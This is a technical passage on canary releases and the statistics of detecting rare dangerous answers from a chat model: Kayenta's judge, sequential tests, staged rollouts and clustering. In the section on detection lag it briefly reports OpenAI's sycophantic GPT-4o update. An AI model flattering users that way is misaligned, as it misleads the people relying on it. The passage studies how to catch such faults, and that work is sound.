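The interval is badly suited to these data. NAG, a numerical software publisher, describes this kind of interval as an estimate of the shift between two continuous distributions that are otherwise the same. A rare failure leaves almost every minute's value unchanged and raises a few. Spinnaker's guide does not specify how the judge calculates the interval when most values are tied, and rounding near zero could affect the result. An operator should therefore test the judge on made-up failure counts before relying on it.

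The table compares the judge with simpler rules for a one-hour canary in the example service. It assumes that the old version never has the failure and that the baseline receives as much traffic as the canary.

| Rule | Smallest result that triggers it | Failure rate it detects half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first confirmed failure | 1 failure | 1 in 6,000 |
| Exact count test at 5% | 5 failures | 1 in 900 |
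| Plain Mann-Whitney test at 98% confidence | 6 failing minutes | 1 in 700 |
| Interval for the shift lies above zero | 38 failing minutes | 1 in 70 |

A failure has to occur in about 1.4% of conversations before the interval rule has an even chance of detecting it. The failure in the running example is 14,000 times rarer. An hour-long canary has a 0.4% chance of containing even one such failure. In the other 99.6% of cases, both lists contain only zeros, and the judge passes the metric on the grounds that the data are identical. That pass counts towards the canary's score, although the metric provides almost no evidence about the failure.

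A longer canary does not solve the problem if each value still covers one minute. Over 24 hours, the interval rule would require about 757 failing minutes out of 1,440, or just over half. It helps more to have each value cover a longer period. With 60 hourly values, the judge would have an even chance of detecting a failure that occurs once in 4,200 conversations. For the one-in-a-million failure, each value would have to cover ten days, so 60 values would take 600 days, whereas an operator who halts at the first failure has 95% power after 30 days.

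The same judge works well on common faults. Suppose 2% of conversations time out on the new version and none do on the old one. About 45 of the canary's 60 minutes would contain a timeout, and the judge would flag the metric about 99% of the time.

### How one failing metric can disappear in the score

The judge labels each metric "Pass", "High" or "Low" and sorts the metrics into groups the operator has defined. A group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass, and the total score is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker suggests starting with a pass threshold of 95 and a "marginal" threshold of 75. The canary ends at once if a run scores below 75. It continues after a score between 75 and 95, but the last run must score at least 95 for the canary to pass.

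The table shows the score when the metric for dangerous answers fails and every other metric passes.

| How the operator has configured the metric | Total score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 metrics in a single group | 95 | pass |
| One of four metrics in a group with a weight of 20% | 95 | pass |
| Alone in a group with a weight of 5% | 95 | pass |
| Alone in a group with a weight of 20% | 80 | marginal |
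| Marked as critical | 0 | fail |

A score of exactly 95 passes. The marginal result does not necessarily stop the release. If the metric fails in the first hour and recovers by the third, the last run can score 100 and the canary passes. This may be reasonable for a brief rise in latency, but it also means that dangerous answers in the first hour would not affect the final verdict.

Marking the metric as critical prevents both problems. If the judge labels a critical metric "High" and the increase exceeds a separate limit for critical failures, the whole canary scores 0. If the baseline is all zeros, the ratio is undefined, so the judge skips the limit check and fails the canary directly.

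However, a metric marked critical still has to show a significant shift before it can stop the rollout, because the setting does not make the judge more sensitive. Under the interval rule, a significant shift takes 38 failing minutes. With the default judge, a single dangerous answer will not stop the rollout, even if the operator has marked "dangerous answers" as critical.

### Faults that standard metrics catch

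Kayenta's approach suits faults that change a metric in most minutes, such as crashes, a high error rate or slower responses. CloudKitchens, a company that runs food-delivery kitchens, built its own canary system around the Mann-Whitney test because that test produced the fewest false positives in the company's trials. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that the system's first version prevented several dozen production bugs a month. Most of the faults it caught were failing or slow requests to modified parts of a service, crashes, and servers running out of memory.

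Kayenta missed faults that had no matching metric. When an engineer accidentally deleted an endpoint (an address where a service receives a particular kind of request), the canary stopped producing metrics for it, so Kayenta had nothing to compare with the baseline. It also could not distinguish an accidental deletion from an intentional one.

In other cases, the canary looked healthier than the old servers while it caused an outage. These releases changed the format of data so that older software could no longer read it. The canary servers could process the new format, so they had fewer errors. CloudKitchens now also tracks whether operations that span several services still work from start to finish.

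A more basic gap arises if a chat service doesn't measure dangerous answers at all. At Meta, every service starts with standard checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) found that most teams never changed these defaults. Checks like these would not detect dangerous answers, so the operator has to export the detector's results as a separate metric.

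Some harmful changes never pass through a canary. Corrupted catalogue data once broke streaming at Netflix, and its canaries missed the problem because no code had changed. According to sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026), Netflix then built a canary for data, which detects corruption in under ten minutes. A chat service whose model searches a collection of documents faces a similar risk whenever someone updates the documents.

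### Replacing the judge

Most of these weaknesses come from the default judge and its settings, and Kayenta lets operators replace that judge. Armory's *Static Judge Canary Analysis (Kayenta)* describes a judge that compares the canary with a fixed value instead of a baseline. An operator could also write one that adds up the failures over the whole canary and applies an exact count test.

Other companies have moved away from relying on the Mann-Whitney test alone. CloudKitchens added Fisher's exact test, which compares the proportion of failed requests in the two versions. Dauginis and Chen found that it performed much better on small data sets and gave useful results sooner. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes sequential tests that Netflix developed.

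An operator can halt a rollout after a single failure without using a statistical judge. The detector can send each suspected failure to a reviewer, and the rollout tool can stop the rollout as soon as the reviewer confirms one. This rule should run alongside Kayenta, which remains useful for latency and common errors.

It is hard to decide what to do before a reviewer has confirmed the failure. CloudKitchens at first rolled back a release whenever any check failed, which caused many unnecessary rollbacks. It now divides its checks into three levels. A failed "critical" check triggers an immediate rollback, a failed "warn" check alerts an engineer who decides whether the problem is real, and a failed "debug" check only leaves a record.

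The "warn" level suits suspected severe failures because almost all flags for a one-in-a-million failure are false, but someone still needs to respond to the alert quickly. CloudKitchens promotes a check to "critical" once it has performed well, and a detector for very rare failures may never build up that track record from live traffic.

No replacement judge can raise the 9.5% power of a one-day canary in the running example, because most such canaries contain no failure.

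### Google's learned expectations

In Google's Canary Analysis Service, a single failed check fails the release, so passing checks can't dilute a failure in an overall score. The service gives the rollout tool a plain verdict without a confidence score. Davidovič and Beyer explain that with a score, each tool would need its own threshold for sufficient evidence, and the score might suggest more precision than the analysis had.

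If an engineer does not choose a test, the service may run dozens of them with different settings and compare the results with those of similar past releases. It considers factors including the program, the location and how recently the servers restarted. When a check usually fails on releases like this one, the service treats the failure as normal and ignores it, so engineers do not have to tune every check by hand. If the service has no relevant history and cannot build one from old releases, it uses its most lenient setting.

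Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if an engineer keeps retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the service eventually learns to accept it. For severe failures, an operator should therefore exclude the check from this learning or require a person to approve each retry.

Some of Google's checks use a t-test, which compares averages and can detect rare events sooner than Kayenta's default judge. On 60 one-minute values with a baseline of zeros, a one-sided t-test at the 5% level would fail a canary with three failing minutes. But if three failing minutes occurred at random across two equally safe versions, all three would fall in the canary about one time in eight. The t-test is therefore sensitive here partly because its false alarm rate exceeds the intended 5%. An exact count test would keep false alarms within that limit, though it needs more failing minutes to fail a canary.

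### Fixed thresholds

Argo Rollouts and Flagger are deployment tools for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. Both can compare a metric with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 1%. Argo Rollouts can also use Kayenta to make the decision. The example in Argo Rollouts' *Kayenta* runs the canary and baseline for an hour, takes one value per minute, and requires a score of 90.

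KL and colleagues explain that Meta generally prefers comparisons with a control, because a fixed limit tight enough to catch small faults can cause false alarms at busy times. Fixed limits work better for stable metrics and large faults.

The strictness of a failure-rate limit also depends on how often the tool checks it. In the example service, the canary serves about 4,170 conversations an hour, so an hourly check needs 42 failures to exceed a 1% limit. In a minute it serves about 69, so one failure exceeds the limit. An operator who checks every minute would stop many good releases over isolated errors. Argo Rollouts and Flagger let the operator require several failed checks before a rollback, but then a single dangerous answer no longer stops the release.

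For a severe failure that the old version never has, the best fixed limit is zero confirmed cases. This limit is more sensitive than any of the statistical comparisons above and easy to explain to the people who must act on it.

Meta also lets teams skip a check on the smallest canaries, where the check has too little power to support a conclusion. This reduces false alarms, because results from small samples had been erratic and crossed thresholds at random. For severe failures, it would be better to keep recording individual cases at that stage, because one confirmed case can be informative even when a comparison of rates is not.

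### How well deployment checks perform in practice

The most detailed published results come from Microsoft. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors updates to Azure, the company's cloud service. The system looks for unusual increases in faults such as crashes and failed requests, identifies which of the many updates in progress probably caused them, and decides whether the damage is serious enough to stop it.

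Gandalf makes a quick decision within about five minutes, using faults that occur within an hour of an update. A slower analysis takes about three hours and covers a 30-day window. The slower analysis matters because some faults appear only when a customer uses a particular feature. More than 32 hours after one update, Gandalf detected a fault that had caused no sudden rise in errors and that a one-hour canary would have missed.

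Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' programs. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall (sensitivity), but they define this as meaning that no bad update caused a high-impact outage. A missed fault that harmed only a few customers would not have lowered the figure.

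The results for the services that manage those machines are easier to check. Across more than 1,200 deployments, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which two were false, and missed two real problems. So 37 of its 39 alarms were correct and it caught 37 of 39 real problems, which makes its precision and recall, as usually defined, both 94.9%. Li and colleagues give its recall as 99.8%, which matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf did not miss a problem. That share is high mainly because most deployments had no problem to miss.

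Kayenta missed both problems because the data was poor. In one case, the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component reported generic timeouts instead of specific errors, which misled the analysis. A better statistical test would probably not have caught either problem.

Newer results from other companies are less complete. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced the false positive rate of its checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in one year. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was too low by 0.5%. Part of the improvement came from a tool that lets teams try a new check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before using it.

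KL and colleagues warn that a team could also reduce false positives by making its checks too lenient. Testing on past incidents guards against this for familiar faults, but it offers little protection against a kind of failure that first appears in the next version, because the past data contain no examples of it.

CloudKitchens' canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter. The number of canary releases grew by 28%, so the number blocked per canary release rose by about 42%. Dauginis and Chen attribute the increase to improvements in the system, but a higher share of faulty releases could also have contributed. To estimate how many faults its canaries miss, the company has people label randomly chosen releases and a language model classify the rest.

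Google had difficulty measuring what its service prevented, because nobody can observe the outage that a blocked release would have caused. The team considered letting some failed releases through as an experiment but expected the results to be too noisy. Instead, it looked for major outages that the service could have stopped but did not. Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also found noticeably more outages in groups that did not use it, although those groups may have differed in other ways.

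These companies can find many of their missed faults because an outage eventually produces complaints, failed requests or an incident report, but a dangerous answer may produce none of these. To apply Google's method to a chat service, the operator would first need another way to find harmful conversations that the canary missed, such as a more thorough review of live traffic after release.

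## Continuous monitoring and widening in stages

The sample sizes so far are for a single analysis, but operators watch a canary while it runs to stop a bad version early and release a good one more widely. Widening in stages collects evidence faster, but most of that evidence arrives when the new version already serves many users.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if the operator runs it once. Each further run on the growing data could produce another false alarm, and an operator who stops at the first significant result doesn't see whether it would disappear with more data. For a two-sided test on normally distributed data, ten equally spaced checks raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. Lindon and Malek point out that an operator who checks indefinitely is certain to reject the new version eventually, even if it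 is no different from the old one.

Repeated testing also raises the false alarm rate when failures are rare. Suppose two equally safe versions run in arms of equal size, and the operator reruns the exact count test after every failure. The chance of a false alarm within the first 20 failures is 9.9%, compared with 2.1% for a single test after the twentieth failure.

Netflix saw its developers repeatedly check results in Kayenta, whose default judge relies on a test meant to be run only once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian simulated this by comparing two identical versions after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. At the 5% level, the Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of 100 runs.

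Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* that a one-time test run early will probably miss small faults, while one run late leaves users exposed to large faults for longer.

### A test that stays valid at every check

A sequential test keeps its false alarm rate no matter how often the operator checks the results. The Netflix version compares the whole distribution of a metric, such as the delay between pressing play and the video starting. For every possible delay, it estimates the share of videos that start within that time. This can reveal a fault that leaves the average delay unchanged but makes very long delays more common.

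Around each version's curve, the test draws a confidence band that is valid at every moment of the canary. After n observations, the band extends this far above and below the curve:

0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

Here e is about 2.718, and α is the allowed chance that the true curve ever leaves the band. When the test compares two versions, each band gets half the total α. With a total α of 1% and 10,000 observations per version, each band extends 3.0 percentage points above and below the estimate. A band for a single analysis would extend 1.7 points, so unlimited checking requires about three times as much data for the same precision.

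The operator raises an alarm as soon as the bands separate in the harmful direction at any delay. In this example, that happens if 70% of videos start within two seconds on the old version and fewer than 64% do on the new one.

Under a second rule, the operator ends the canary and accepts the new version once the data rule out any harmful difference larger than a chosen tolerance, such as 10 percentage points. Without this rule, a canary of a harmless version could run forever. The chance of a wrong conclusion from the two rules together is at most α.

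Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian report two cases from Netflix, both at an α of 1%. In the first, a new version lengthened the playback delay, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. The rise in the median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the second, a bug stopped videos from starting on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's existing one-time tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Much of the time saved probably came from not having to wait for a scheduled analysis. Both cases also involved events that happen very often.

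### Why the speed does not carry over to rare failures

For a single analysis, the same paper gives the number of observations that each version needs:

n = 2 ln(4/α) / r²

where r is the half-width of the confidence band around the difference between the versions. To narrow the band to 1 in 10,000 at an α of 1%, the operator needs

n = 2 × ln(400) / 0.0001² ≈ 1.2 billion

conversations per arm. The 1% canary would take 33 years to serve them. With a band that stays valid at every check, the number rises to about 3.8 billion, or 105 years. Yet a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing in the canary within seven hours.

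The method is slow here because its band is as wide for rare outcomes as for common ones. The band must be wide enough for outcomes that occur half the time, whose counts vary the most. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.0001 for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The band therefore allows for about 2,500 times the variance of the rare failure.

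Adjusting for past data also helps little in detecting rare severe failures. Lindon and colleagues halved the average number of observations in a Netflix test by adjusting for each device's performance before the update. This worked because slow devices tend to stay slow. But almost no users have a severe failure on record, so their histories predict very little.

Netflix also applied its method to the time between events, as with the failed starts. This assumes that the typical gap stays the same throughout the canary. That is reasonable for a test that ends in seconds, but a canary that waits weeks for rare failures will run through busy and quiet hours, when the gap differs. For events that arrive slowly, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian suggest comparing the number of events in each version instead.

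### Sequential tests on failure counts

Lindon and Malek provide such a test. Like the exact count test, it uses only the failures and the traffic split, but the operator can update it after every failure. It calculates the odds that the versions differ, starting from even odds. If the canary has had x failures, the control has had c, and the canary receives a share q of the conversations being compared, the odds under a uniform prior are

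odds = [x! c! / (x + c + 1)!] / [qˣ (1 − q)ᶜ]

The operator raises an alarm when the odds reach 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%. If the versions are equally safe, the odds change like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

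With arms of equal size and no failures in the control, the odds are 2⁷/8 = 16 after seven failures and 28 after eight. The alarm therefore requires eight failures, compared with five in a one-time test. For a new failure that occurs once in a million conversations, the 1% canary must run for 102 days instead of 67 to reach 80% power.

A different prior can remove this disadvantage. An operator who is confident that the old version never fails in this way can test only the possibility that every failure comes from the canary. The odds then double with each canary failure and pass 20 at the fifth, but a single failure in the control permanently reduces them to zero.

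A larger control helps much more. If all other traffic serves as the control and the first failure occurs in the canary, the odds are 0.5/0.01 = 50, which triggers the alarm immediately. If the control has already had one failure, the odds after a canary failure are only 17, and the alarm requires a second canary failure.

Operators who receive their data in batches can also use group sequential tests, which divide the permitted false alarm rate among a limited number of analyses. Spotify uses these tests, and its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* recommends considering how the data arrive and whether the operator can estimate the largest sample the experiment will reach. Group sequential tests suit a canary whose reviewers confirm failures once a day, but the division must account for the overlap between successive analyses. Dividing 5% equally among 30 daily checks would require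 ten failures in the canary and none in the control to raise an alarm, which is more than the test that allows unlimited checking requires.

None of these tests corrects for related failures. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a sequential test at Uber that exceeded its intended false alarm rate because one user's sessions tend to resemble each other. The team corrected the test by dividing users into ten random groups and recalculating the metric with each group left out, which shows how much the metric varies when that resemblance is taken into account. With only a handful of severe failures, most groups would contain none, so counting each affected user once is simpler.

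### Halting at the first failure or the third

Vaccine regulators face a similar choice when they monitor rare side effects. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, studied a test that the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US government project, uses to monitor new vaccines. The test compares the number of side effects so far, c, with the number expected if the vaccine is safe, μ. It raises an alarm when

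(μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the planned length of the monitoring and on the minimum number of events that the investigators require before an alarm.

The same test can monitor a canary when the old version's failure rate is well measured. If that rate is 1 in 100,000, a 1% canary of a version that is no worse averages one failure a day. The table applies Kulldorff and Silva's results to a canary that runs for up to 20 days, with a 5% false alarm rate. The average times include only canaries that raise an alarm.

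| Minimum failures before an alarm | Power if the rate doubles | Average time to alarm if it doubles | Average time to alarm if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 7.0 days | 7 hours |
| 3 | 93.6% | 6.6 days | 8 hours |
| 6 | 94.8% | 6.6 days | 14 hours |
| 10 | 95.7% | 7.0 days | 24 hours |

Requiring at least three failures before an alarm increases the power to detect a doubled failure rate and shortens the average time to detect it. Without this minimum, the first failure triggers an alarm only if it occurs within 14 minutes, and such an early failure is weak evidence about the new version. Giving up those early alarms lets the operator lower the threshold for later ones, so the third failure triggers an alarm if it occurs within 10.2 hours instead of 9.0.

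Kulldorff and Silva consider it reasonable to require a minimum of three to six events before the test can signal. They warn against adding a minimum without recalculating the threshold, because the false alarm rate then falls below the permitted level and the test loses power.

This advice does not apply to a failure that the old version never has. Suppose the old version has served 99% of traffic for 30 days, or 297 million conversations, without the failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about 1 in 100 million. If the new version were equally safe, a canary of 3 million conversations would have at most a 3% chance of containing even one failure. The first confirmed case is therefore strong evidence that the new version is less safe, and waiting for the third would roughly double the canary's length.

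An operator can use both rules, halting at the first confirmed failure of a kind that the old version has not shown and using a sequential test for kinds with a known rate. While reviewers check a suspected first case, the operator can postpone the next scheduled increase in traffic share.

### Widening in stages

A staged rollout reaches 3 million conversations much sooner than a fixed 1% canary. Uber's example template has five one-day stages at 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Until the last stage, the control group is the same size as the group with the new version, so that changes in the traffic split do not distort the comparison.

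The table shows the chat service with one day each at 1%, 5% and 25%, assuming a perfect detector and a failure rate of one in a million.

| Day | Traffic share | Conversations that day | Total so far | Chance of at least one failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 500,000 | 600,000 | 45% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 million | 3.1 million | 95% |

Three days of staged widening give the same power as a month at 1% of traffic, with about three failures expected if nobody intervenes. But the third day supplies 81% of the conversations, so an operator who widens to 100% after two days without an observed failure skips most of the test.

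One schedule that Zhao and colleagues tested at Uber prevents this by allowing full release only after the test has enough power to detect a fault of a chosen size. For the one-in-a-million failure, that means waiting until the new version has served about 3 million conversations.

### What a small traffic share protects against

On average, the first failure takes 1/p conversations, or a million in the running example, whatever the traffic share. The share matters after that, because the new version keeps serving users until the operator recognises the failure and halts the rollout. The expected number of failures is

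1 + (traffic share × daily conversations × failure rate × detection lag in days)

| Traffic share | Average wait for the first failure | Further failures during a three-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days | 0.3 |
| 5% | 2 days | 1.5 |
| 25% | 9.6 hours | 7.5 |
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 30 |

With a three-day lag, a 1% canary prevents almost 30 of the dangerous answers that a full release would cause. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the same lag results in 3,000 failures at full release and 30 in a 1% canary.

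Three days is a realistic lag for a fault in a model's behaviour. OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic GPT-4o update from Thursday to Friday, but the problem was not clear until Sunday. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In the running example, an extra day at full release would add ten dangerous answers.

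Other faults last longer. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from Anthropic about a bug that worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, 2025. Anthropic announced on September 12 that its engineers had found the causes of the reported problems (*Model output quality*, 2025). If a dangerous fault in the example service went unnoticed for 30 days, it would cause 300 dangerous answers at full release and three at a 1% release.

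A staged rollout protects users much less if its stages are shorter than the lag between a failure and its recognition. Suppose the chat service follows the three-day schedule above and moves to 100% on day 4, and the operator takes three days to recognise a failure. If the first failure occurs halfway through day 3, the operator halts the rollout halfway through day 6. By then, about 26 further dangerous answers have reached users, nearly as many as if the service had skipped the stages.

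The operator could instead return everyone to the old version after day 3 and wait for the reviewers to finish. The new version would then produce about three dangerous answers on average, however long the review took. Some users would see the model change twice, and a good version would reach everyone a few days later.

### Letting the data set the next stage

Fixed schedules widen a release at the same pace whether the evidence is strong or weak. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes setting a budget for the total harm of a rollout and a small permitted chance of exceeding it. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget remains and chooses the largest share of traffic that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within the permitted limit.

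Uber tested a similar rule in simulation, using a fault that changed a metric by about a twentieth from its normal value of 70%. The rule detected the fault after 52 hours on average, compared with 63 hours for a fixed schedule of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users. Harmless features reached all users after 47 hours instead of 61. The gains are modest, and each detection took about 12,000 observations, far fewer than are needed to detect a rare severe failure.

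Both methods also have a weakness with severe failures. They estimate from the data how much the metric varies, and that estimate is zero if no failure has occurred. The basic formulas would then let the operator go straight to 50%, the highest share that either algorithm assigns. Li, Mao and Bojinov offer an extension for metrics that do not follow a bell curve.

A budget for rare failures can use counts directly. Suppose the new version has served n conversations without a failure, and the operator begins with a uniform prior for the failure rate. The chance that the next m conversations contain at least k failures is then

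[m / (n + m)]ᵏ

If the operator wants at most a 5% chance of five or more failures in the next stage, that stage can be about 1.2 times as large as all earlier stages combined. A release that starts with a 1% share on the first day would then have daily shares of about 1.2%, 2.7%, 6%, 13% and 30%, and its total would pass 3 million conversations on day 6.

By the same calculation, the jump from 1% to 5% in the three-day schedule has a 40% chance of causing five or more failures. That estimate is pessimistic because the uniform prior does not include evidence from testing before the canary. An operator with good evidence from earlier tests can widen the release faster, and one whose detection lag exceeds a day should make each stage longer.

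### Harm that appears late

Some harm becomes visible only after a delay, even with a perfect detector. A user might follow a model's medical advice and report an injury a week later. In vaccine monitoring, investigators count side effects within a fixed number of days after each dose, so Kulldorff and Silva treat the count for a given day as unknown until that period has passed.

The same rule works for a canary. If harm takes seven days to appear, only conversations at least seven days old count as exposure. A 30-day canary at 1% then has 2.3 million usable conversations, and its power falls from 95% to 90%.

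The effect on the three-day schedule is much worse. At the end of day 3, none of the 3.1 million conversations is old enough to count. If the service moves to full release on day 4, the results from the first three days are not complete until the end of day 10, after about 70 more dangerous answers. Starting with two weeks at 1% would give seven days of usable conversations and 50% power before the first widening.

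A fault may also need time to occur. The bug that made Anthropic's coding assistant lose its earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a ten-minute canary could not have detected it, however much traffic it received. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff also missed the bug in their own use, partly because they ran different builds from the public one.

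Other harm builds up over many conversations. OpenAI concluded that in the sycophantic update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. An operator has to keep the same users on the new version throughout the canary to detect such effects. If the router assigns a version separately for each conversation, a user in a 1% canary will rarely get the new version twice.

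### Fitting the canary between releases

The time available for a canary depends on how often the operator releases new versions. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, the example service's canary could reach 3 million conversations with 0.43% of traffic. It would need 4.3% with weekly releases and 30% with daily releases.

Companies with many small changes often run several rollouts at once. Uber does this by assigning users to each rollout separately. If ten changes each have an independent 5% canary and one change causes a dangerous answer, the affected user has a 63% chance of being in no other canary. If so, that single failure identifies the change. Otherwise, engineers have to investigate two or more candidates.

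Long canaries also delay improvements. Li, Mao and Bojinov note that these delays add up quickly for companies that release thousands of features a year. A delay can also prolong severe failures that the new version would fix. Suppose the old version gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations and the new version never does. The old version would give about 297 dangerous answers during a 30-day canary at 1%, compared with about 27 during the three-day staged rollout.

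## Failures that the canary's traffic does not trigger

The power figures so far assume that the canary's conversations are a fair sample of those the full service will handle. If a failure occurs only in one kind of use, and the canary's traffic includes none of that use, the canary cannot reveal the failure however long it runs.

### Power against a mixture of uses

An operator can divide all conversations into kinds, such as short and long ones, and write the failure rate as a sum:

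p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here wᵢ is the weight of kind i, meaning its share of all traffic, and pᵢ is the failure rate within that kind. The canary has its own weights, v₁ to vₖ, so its failure rate is v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₖpₖ. The canary's power depends on this second sum. A kind with zero weight in the canary adds nothing to the sum, even if every conversation of that kind fails.

Suppose the one-in-a-million failure in the running example occurs only when a user resumes a conversation after an hour's break. Resumed conversations make up 1% of all traffic, and one in 10,000 of them fails. The table shows what a 1% canary can detect, depending on how many resumed conversations it contains.

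| Resumed conversations, as a share of the canary | Failure rate in the canary | Days for 95% power | Power after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | over 99.9% |
| 1%, as in all traffic | 1 in 1 million | 30 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 300 | 26% |
| None | 0 | never | 0 |

The first row shows that an operator who knows which kind of use is risky can cut the canary's duration to a tenth by sending it more traffic of that kind.

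The rule of three has the same limitation. After 3 million conversations without a failure, the upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate applies only to the canary's mix of uses. If that mix left out resumed conversations, the data don't bound their failure rate. They could all fail, which would mean 100,000 failures a day after full release.

### How a kind of use goes missing

The simplest reason a canary's traffic does not trigger a failure is that its users are unrepresentative. A canary that serves one country gets almost no traffic in most languages, and one that serves volunteers includes too many enthusiasts. Assigning users at random solves this problem but does not guarantee a representative sample of machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. A canary that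 ran only on Nvidia chips would have no power to detect a fault that occurs only on Google's.

A canary run during a quiet hour rarely triggers faults that need heavy load, such as database write conflicts. A canary with too many servers for its traffic will also miss them, so Google recommends that the canary's share of the load match its share of the machines. A canary that runs only on a Tuesday receives no weekend traffic. Running it for a full week covers every hour of the week once.

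Some newly installed code does not run until the operator changes a setting or switches on a feature, or until a new kind of data arrives. A canary of the installation can serve millions of requests without running that code.

A canary can easily miss failures that occur only in long sessions, because those sessions take time to develop. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google advises that a canary last at least as long as one job. If a fault appears only on the third day of a conversation, a two-day canary has no power to detect it at any traffic share. The router can also break up long sessions. If it sends each message to the new version with a probability of 1%, only one in 10,000 pairs of consecutive messages will go entirely to the new version. A fault that requires two consecutive messages on the new version then gets a hundredth of the exposure it would get if each user stayed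 on one version.

Misuse is the hardest use to sample, because much of it starts only after the public release. People who want to break a model's safeguards may not know that a canary exists, and they cannot choose to be in it. If one of them finds a prompt that works only on the new version and posts it online, a 1% canary will give that version to about one in 100 of the people who try the prompt. The rest will see it fail and probably lose interest. After full release, the prompt works for everyone who copies it, so this misuse's share of traffic and the harm it causes can both rise within hours.

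Operators can partly make up for this by attacking the model themselves. OpenAI has internal and external testers try to break the safeguards of major new models before launch. Such tests measure how often a known attack succeeds (pᵢ in the sum above), but not the share of future traffic that will consist of that attack (wᵢ).

### Failures that cluster by user

A canary provides less information than its size suggests if failures cluster among a few users, even when its traffic has the right mixture of uses. For example, someone who often asks about combining medicines might get several dangerous answers, while thousands of other users get none.

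Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user in the canary, and ρ measures how strongly conversations from the same user resemble each other. For a rare failure, ρ is roughly the probability that a conversation fails given that another from the same user failed. The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent conversations needed to estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

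In the running example, suppose one user in 100,000 is vulnerable, and 10% of that user's conversations contain the failure. The overall failure rate is still one in a million, and ρ is about 0.1. If each user holds 20 conversations a month and stays on one version, a 30-day canary at 1% serves 3 million conversations from 150,000 users. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the effective sample size is about 1 million.

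The effective sample size gives a power of roughly 64% instead of 95%. A group of 150,000 users contains 1.5 vulnerable users on average, and each has an 88% chance of at least one failure in 20 conversations, so the exact power is 1 − e^(−1.5 × 0.88), or 73%. Extending the canary with the same users can raise this to at most 78%, because 22% of such groups contain no vulnerable user.

Including more users solves the problem without adding traffic.

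| How the router fills the 1% canary for 30 days | Users reached | Design effect | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same users throughout | 150,000 | 2.9 | 73% |
| New users every three days | 1.5 million | 1.1 | 94% |
| Each conversation assigned separately | 2.7 million | 1.02 | 95% |

The last option cannot detect harm that builds up over a user's successive conversations. Replacing the users every three days keeps nearly all the power and still lets the operator follow each user briefly. An operator worried about slower harm could keep a small fraction of the canary's users for the whole month.

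Clustering also causes false alarms when the operator compares two versions. With a design effect of 2.9, the chance variation in the measured difference is 1.7 times what the formula for independent conversations gives. A one-sided test designed for a 5% false alarm rate then has a rate of about 17%, if the counts are large enough for the formula to apply.

Conversations can also cluster by machine. Suppose the new version fails only on one kind of server, which makes up 1% of the fleet. A canary on three randomly chosen servers has a 3% chance of including one of that kind, however many conversations it serves. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, a fault in the machines also produced clustering by user because the router was "sticky". Once it had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send the same user's follow-up messages there too, so some users had many bad answers while others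 saw nothing wrong.

### Four documented incidents

The table summarises four incidents involving eight separate faults. It draws on the companies' own reports, including Google's account of its June 2025 outage, which Ventrata, a customer, reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

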